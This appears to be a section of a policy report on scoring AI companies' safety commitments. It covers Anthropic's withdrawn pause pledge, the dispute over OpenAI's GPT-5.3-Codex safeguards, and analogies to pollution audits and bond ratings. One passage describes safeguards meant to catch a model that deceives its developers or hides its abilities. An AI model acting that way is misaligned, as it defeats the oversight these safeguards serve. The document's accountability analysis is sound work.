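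Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the pause commitment, and collected evidence that Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to. When a skeptic complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the bold type on the second page. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that people had made career decisions because of the commitment.

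Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, was more critical, writing that many of the company's staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much firmer in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be.

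The 2023 policy did allow Anthropic to amend it, and anyone who read all of it could have seen that the pause commitment might not last. But its warning about competitors was much narrower than Karnofsky's summary suggests. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency. The 2024 version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic used its general power to rewrite the policy rather than either exception, since by its own account the feared situation had not arisen.

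Anthropic doesn't seem to have violated its policy by changing it, but it did take back something it had encouraged people to rely on. A scorekeeper can record that withdrawal without deciding whether the new policy is better. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

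### Scoring the same change under three rules

The verdict on the pause commitment depends on which text the scorekeeper uses.

| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the text in force | Nothing left to judge after February 24, 2026 | Deleting a promise before it becomes expensive |
| Judge by the original text | Broken if Anthropic ever goes ahead without the safeguards it promised in 2023 | Keeping promises, including bad ones, and promising little in the first place |
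| Record withdrawals separately | Withdrawn on February 24, 2026, with notice and reasons | Announcing a change openly and early |

Judging a company by the policy text in force is the simplest method, and it is fair to a company that learns its policy was mistaken. But it would let a company make an impressive promise, get credit for years, and drop the promise just before having to keep it.

Judging by the original text prevents this, but is hard to do here. The 2023 text includes the right to amend, so a scorekeeper who takes all of it literally ends up applying the first rule. Anthropic had also left its safeguards for ASL-4 and above to be defined later, so nobody can check whether a model released in 2027 at those levels has the safeguards "promised in 2023".

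Recording withdrawals separately seems best, but a company could abuse this rule too, by withdrawing every promise the day before it is due. So the scorekeeper should publish how many promises each company has withdrawn and how much notice it gave. Karnofsky and his critics agree at least that early notice is better. He argued that waiting until the "last possible moment" would have set a worse example for other companies, and thezvi thanked Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep the commitment.

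Corporate climate targets show how much withdrawn commitments can affect a score. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, a 2025 study by Jiang, Kim and Lu in Nature Climate Change, examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (8%) missed their targets, 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, and the remaining 633 met theirs.

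If the disappeared targets are left out, 88% of the companies succeeded (633 out of 721). If they count as failures, only 61% did (633 out of 1,041). The 88% figure is probably too high, because a company that is about to miss a target has more reason to stop mentioning it. The 61% figure may be too low, since some of the 320 could have met their targets without reporting it. As with the open predictions in AI 2027, a scorekeeper can publish all three counts (633 met, 88 missed and 320 disappeared) instead of guessing how the unreported ones turned out.

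Companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and no significant stock market reaction. The companies' press coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced the targets. Anthropic, however, announced the change to its pause commitment, and newspapers reported it widely. The promise it left out of its web summary in March 2025 is a closer parallel to the missed targets.

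### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was its first launch treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as against hackers. The misalignment safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes them as safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside OpenAI.

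The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI may also have broken the law, because California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it didn't need the safeguards. It read the framework as requiring them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it. That report came out with the model, so anyone who had relied on the stricter reading learned of the narrower one only then.

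The critics read the wording to mean that the High rating is enough on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In an article for the Midas Project, a party to the dispute, Gallagher reported that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

OpenAI's defense works only if it is right about what the framework requires and right that the model lacks long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also disputes the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group. It skipped the misalignment safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that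 the model lacked autonomy. It was more cautious about hacking, where it applied the High rating without definitive evidence that the model had the capability.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. Without an official finding, a scorekeeper can't treat the alleged violation as established or take the office's silence as evidence that OpenAI complied.

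### Settling the meaning in advance

Other companies have interpreted their frameworks in their own favor. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reported, xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had done additional ones.

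A scorekeeper who handles such cases one at a time can easily accept an excuse from one company and reject a similar one from another, depending on which it trusts more. To avoid this, the scorekeeper needs a rule for unclear wording before any dispute begins. A workable one might be:

1. When a company publishes a policy, two people with no ties to it separately write down what each commitment requires and what triggers it.
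2. If they disagree, the scorekeeper asks the company which reading is right, gives it a month to answer and publishes the answer.
3. If the company doesn't answer, the stricter reading applies.
4. Any later clarification applies only to models released at least a month after it.

The third step resembles a common contract rule under which courts read unclear terms against the party that wrote them. It gives companies a reason to be clear. It could also encourage them to fill their policies with phrases like "where appropriate", but readers could at least see that such a policy commits the company to very little.

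OpenAI published the relevant framework in April 2025. If a scorekeeper had asked then when the cybersecurity safeguards applied, OpenAI could have answered that this also depended on a model's autonomy, and it would have been fair to judge GPT-5.3-Codex by that standard. If OpenAI hadn't answered, the scorekeeper would have used the stricter reading, and the verdict would depend on whether OpenAI had used the model heavily inside the company without the safeguards. But nobody announced before the launch that an unanswered question would lead to the stricter reading, so it would be unfair to impose that reading now.

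### Seven labels for outcomes

A scorekeeper could cover nearly all of these situations with seven labels:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The commitment came due, and evidence shows that the company did what it promised |
| Broken | It came due, its meaning was clear, and the company did not do it |
| Late | The company did it after the deadline |
| Weakened | The commitment remains but now requires less |
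| Withdrawn | The company removed it |
| Disputed | The outcome depends on an unsettled reading or an unsettled fact |
| Untested | The situation it covers has not arisen |

A commitment can receive several labels over time. Each label needs a date, and a later one shouldn't erase an earlier one. For example, a company that misses a deadline and then abolishes it has both been late and weakened its commitment.

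In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic reported that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and it changed the policy to extend the limit to six months. It also reported that its tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Both lapses were minor, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic disclosed them. Scorekeepers should note who found each problem so that the most candid companies don't look the worst.

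| Commitment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Untested, then withdrawn in February 2026 | Anthropic never announced that a model had outrun its safeguards |
| Anthropic: test every three months | Late, then weakened in October 2024 | Three days late; the limit is now six months |
| Anthropic: build a fixed safety margin into its tests | Broken, then withdrawn in October 2024 | Anthropic's own review found the gap |
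| Anthropic: define ASL-4 tests in advance | Withdrawn in March 2025 | Removed two months before ASL-3 safeguards began |
| Anthropic: report on sabotage risks for models well beyond Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept for Claude Opus 4.6 | Report published in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Weakened in July 2026 | Now at least 200 employees |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating | Disputed | No agreement on the wording or on the model's autonomy |

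Some of these verdicts are debatable. Anthropic said it restricted access to the unredacted reports because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive, which may well be sensible. The verdict "weakened" is still accurate, because fewer people inside the company can now check whether the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic made the original promise in February 2026 and changed it less than five months later.

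"Untested" is the label most likely to go out of date. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead applies only to models above its research threshold, and it has revised that threshold twice since February. Under version 3.4, one way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration looks likely. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. When Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, a scorekeeper will need to record which version of the definition the company used and what evidence it gave about its competitors.

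## Who pays the scorekeeper, and who can compel answers

Only Anthropic has all the evidence on whether its models have crossed its research threshold, and only OpenAI knows how heavily it used GPT-5.3-Codex internally. A scorekeeper can ask for this evidence, but the companies can refuse or set conditions unless a body with legal powers demands it. Somebody also has to pay for the scorekeeper's work, and experience with pollution audits and bond ratings suggests that checkers go easier on a company when it pays them.

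### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an outside firm audit their emissions every year. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its license for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

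*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system at 473 factories, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for the new rules and left the rest under the old ones. They assigned each factory in the first group an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

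Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from better auditors.

Pollution from the factories also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

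The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat visits. The repeat visits made cheating risky. Each audit visit had a 20% chance of being checked, so an auditor who invented the results of ten would have an 89% chance of at least one check.

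AI companies' auditors have the same conflict of interest, so the finding about false reports probably applies fairly well to them. The finding about pollution applies only if somebody acts on the reports. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and factories knew that it often imposed penalties.

Two of the remedies would also be harder to copy. Random assignment needs a good supply of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while Anthropic and OpenAI both already use METR. Repeat checks work best when two honest teams would get nearly the same result, as they should when rerunning a test on the same model. But honest teams may well disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the White House items, so whoever pays an auditor would have to judge its accuracy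 over many items and not punish a single mismatch.

### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay the agencies, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's had done so, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) explain in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

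Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this delay to compare S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. When investors still paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy is unlikely to explain this, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

S&P didn't choose its date at random, so something else at the agency could have changed at about the same time. The strongest evidence that the fees were responsible is that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Even so, the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before.

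The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It concludes that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and notes that even around the 2008 financial crisis, bonds with better ratings defaulted less often. That shows the ratings were in roughly the right order, but they could still have been too generous. If top-rated bonds default 5% of the time and lower-rated ones 20%, the order is right, but an investor who expected 1% and 4% has been badly misled.

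For AI companies, the study suggests looking hardest at auditors with a lot of money at stake and at borderline safety cases. A rating agency can afford to lose one of its thousands of issuers, but an evaluator with three big AI companies as customers might lose a third of its income if one left. Mistakes in AI audits are also harder to discover. A bond eventually either pays or defaults, but a dangerous model may cause no harm for years, and during that time a lenient auditor would appear to be right.

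### Five ways to fund a scorekeeper

No source of money is best on every count:

| Who pays | Independence | Access to evidence | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Free of the companies, but may try to please subscribers | Public documents and products on sale | Needs enough subscribers |
| The companies scored | Weak if they choose the scorekeeper | Potentially the best | Good while companies want the work |
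| Donors | Depends on the donors' views and investments | By invitation | Depends on a few grants |
| Universities | Good, unless researchers need company money or computing power | By invitation | The university lasts, but a project may not |
| A levy or the state | Free of any one company, but exposed to politics | Can come with legal powers | Stable while the government supports it |

Readers funded Mark Hulbert's newsletter ratings for 36 years before he turned to the newsletters themselves for funding. But paying readers can distort ratings too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want high yields but face rules that make poorly rated bonds expensive to hold, so they benefit from generous ratings. An AI scorekeeper whose subscribers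 mostly distrust the industry could be similarly tempted to give harsh verdicts.

Donor-funded evaluators face suspicion about their politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has paid a lot of attention to the risks of advanced AI. Such ties make an evaluator's verdicts easier to dismiss, even though they don't show that its results are wrong. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades are likewise easier to dismiss because the institute has called for a ban on superintelligence.

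Universities might be most useful for checking other people's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They are less suited to maintaining a record for decades, because researchers move on after they publish. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, for instance, stop at the end of 2024.

Governments can fund a scorekeeper for a long time and give it legal powers, but they may also want particular answers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the American government's center for AI safety had begun reporting informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The White House has praised the companies for policing themselves, so it has an interest in findings that they do it well.

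A levy could avoid some of this. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a nonprofit board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and funded it mainly through a fee on those companies. The board decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. But the companies still choose their own auditors. In an AI version, every large developer could pay into a fund and a board could assign the evaluators, as in Gujarat. Small scorekeepers with other funding would still need to watch the board.

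### What the laws require

California and New York have laws on the safety frameworks of large AI developers, and the European Union has a code of practice backed by its AI Act.

| Rule | What it requires | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
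| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Signatories of the safety chapter adopt a framework, follow it and send regulators a report on each covered model | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

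The California law turns some commitments into legal duties, so the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex matters beyond OpenAI's reputation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

But the law holds companies to the current text of their frameworks. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In 2025, before the law took effect, OpenAI narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models. The publication rule would have helped outsiders notice the change but would not have prevented it.

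The fines differ enormously. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about eight minutes, while three percent of a year's revenue is nearly $2 billion. For a large company, the main harm from a California violation would probably be the official finding that it had broken its word.

Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way. Signing is one way to show compliance. The AI Office can request documents and evaluate models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The public sees much less, because under the code, companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. California likewise keeps companies' incident reports confidential and publishes anonymous totals, so a scorekeeper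 may learn that incidents happened without learning whose models were involved.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that deceive consumers, even where no law deals specifically with AI. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The standard covers claims such as "we tested this model for dangerous abilities", and can cover promises that a company isn't keeping. A sincere forecast that turns out wrong is much harder to challenge.

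The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce its demands. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

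These are the records a scorekeeper lacks, but FTC investigations are mostly confidential, and the public may see little unless the agency brings a case or reaches a settlement. A subpoena is not evidence that a company did anything wrong, so a scorekeeper should record it without changing any verdict. A first offense usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

The FTC's chairman also helps to lead the White House body that deals with the AI companies, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). He attended the December meeting at which the companies agreed on deadlines for carrying out their September accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The agency with the power to challenge the companies' statements now has a chairman who also helps to negotiate them, though this doesn't show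 that he would go easy on the companies.

### Who chooses the accord's auditors

The September accord lets each company choose its auditor. It asks companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether their safety controls work, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

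| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Not specified, but companies agreed to "hire" |
| Repeat checks | None | 20% of readings | None announced |
| If the audit finds a problem | The regulator can impose penalties | The regulator can impose penalties | The company fixes it, with oversight from its board |

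So the accord has more in common with the system that produced false reports in 29% of audits. Its penalties are also weaker, because the government announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported. The White House task force told companies to report incidents and warned that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the accord itself creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

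The accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore meet the commitment with an audit of every control, while another could meet it with an auditor who agrees to a narrow scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gap is easy to see in the accord's text.

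Companies must hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and put minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. On January 1, 2027, a scorekeeper will be able to record whether each company met the hiring deadline, but will not know whether the controls work.

At least two companies had a strong claim to have met the deadline before the White House announced it on December 3. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16 and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. The entries for Google, Meta, Nvidia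 and SpaceX will be more informative, though some of these companies may have had similar arrangements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

### Does scoring punish specific promises?

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors also illustrate a serious objection to scoring commitments: if scorekeepers count only broken promises, a company is safest promising nothing, or something too vague to break. In September Sam Altman had matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the November agreements and praised OpenAI's choice of partners, but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge. On that reading, OpenAI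 has an unmet promise on its record, while a company that pledged nothing and hired no assessors has a clean one.

California's law has the same weakness. Companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, so their lawyers have a reason to write weak ones.

A scorekeeper can reduce the problem by asking every company the same questions, whether or not it has promised anything. Suppose there are ten indicators, such as "gives an outside evaluator the same access as employees". A company gets two points for each practice it can show, plus one if it had promised it. It gets zero if it neither promised the practice nor shows any evidence of it, and loses a point if it promised and didn't deliver. Here are five imaginary companies:

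| Company | Practices promised | Practices shown | Promises kept | Points out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 10 | 8 | 80% | 22 |
| Quiet but careful | 0 | 9 | No promises | 18 |
| Cautious | 2 | 4, including both promised | 100% | 10 |
| Silent | 0 | 3 | No promises | 6 |
| All talk | 10 | 0 | 0% | −10 |

The cautious company ranks first by share of promises kept, but by points it ranks well behind the ambitious one, which broke two promises but did twice as much. A company no longer benefits from staying silent under the points system, because it gets no points for an indicator if it has nothing to show.

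Under these rules, a company stands to win or lose one point on each promise, so it can expect to gain from a promise it is more than 50% likely to keep. Scorekeepers can change that threshold by changing the penalty. If a broken promise loses *c* points and a kept one earns one extra point, a company can expect to gain when its chance of keeping the promise is above *c*/(1 + *c*). A four-point penalty would discourage promises that a company is less than 80% likely to keep. This is probably better for readers who rely on the promises, but it would also discourage some ambitious promises.

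The scheme works reasonably well on the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework. Anthropic promised one and published it, so it gets three points. Mistral promised one but didn't publish it, so it loses a point. DeepSeek did neither and gets zero. Mistral scores below DeepSeek, which is defensible because Mistral had the benefit of signing. The ranking may still seem unfair to a company that at least signed, but the one-point gap is small compared with their distance from Anthropic.

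It also ranks the ambitious company above the quiet one, which does more, so the scorekeeper should publish, next to each company's total, the number of practices it has shown. A promise that isn't on the list gets no credit, and Anthropic's original promise to pause might not have been on any list in 2023. Companies could also learn to do only the minimum for each indicator. The scorekeeper would have to revise the list regularly, while keeping some questions unchanged so that readers can compare years.

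No one yet knows whether scoring would make AI companies more specific or more vague. Hulbert's experience is mildly encouraging, because newsletter editors became less vague once he tracked them, although his rankings left out the vaguest. Scoring companies on common indicators of what they do avoids that gap, because it covers even companies that say nothing.

### Replies, corrections and conflicts of interest

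Before publishing, a scorekeeper should show each company the draft verdict and the evidence, and give it a fixed time to respond. The four weeks that the Brennan Center gave Amazon seem reasonable. If the company and the scorekeeper still disagree, the scorekeeper can print the reply beside the verdict.

The company shouldn't be able to block publication. METR's review of OpenAI's fine-tuning tests needed OpenAI's approval. That may have been a reasonable condition for access to confidential work, but readers should know about it because it could affect what the review includes. If a reviewer needs to protect real secrets, the agreement can list the kinds of information the company may remove, and the reviewer can state how much the company removed.

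A scorekeeper should publish dated corrections beside the original verdicts and have an independent person hear appeals, since few people judge complaints about their own work well. Careful records help defend against a libel suit like the one Hulbert won, but a small scorekeeper still needs insurance or a backer who will pay for lawyers.

Rules on conflicts of interest have to cover owners and donors as well as customers. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of the rating agency from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to the bonds of companies in which those shareholders had important investments. The difference was greater when their stakes were larger or had been held longer. A list of Moody's customers would not have revealed this possible reason for leniency.

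Anthropic's rule that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate is a sensible start. A scorekeeper could apply the same rule to its staff and publish its main donors' holdings in AI companies. People also shouldn't grade safety controls they helped design. Some conflicts will be unavoidable in a field this small, and disclosing them doesn't remove them. A second team with different funding could rescore a random fifth of the verdicts each year, as the engineering colleges did with the auditors' readings, and publish how often it disagreed.
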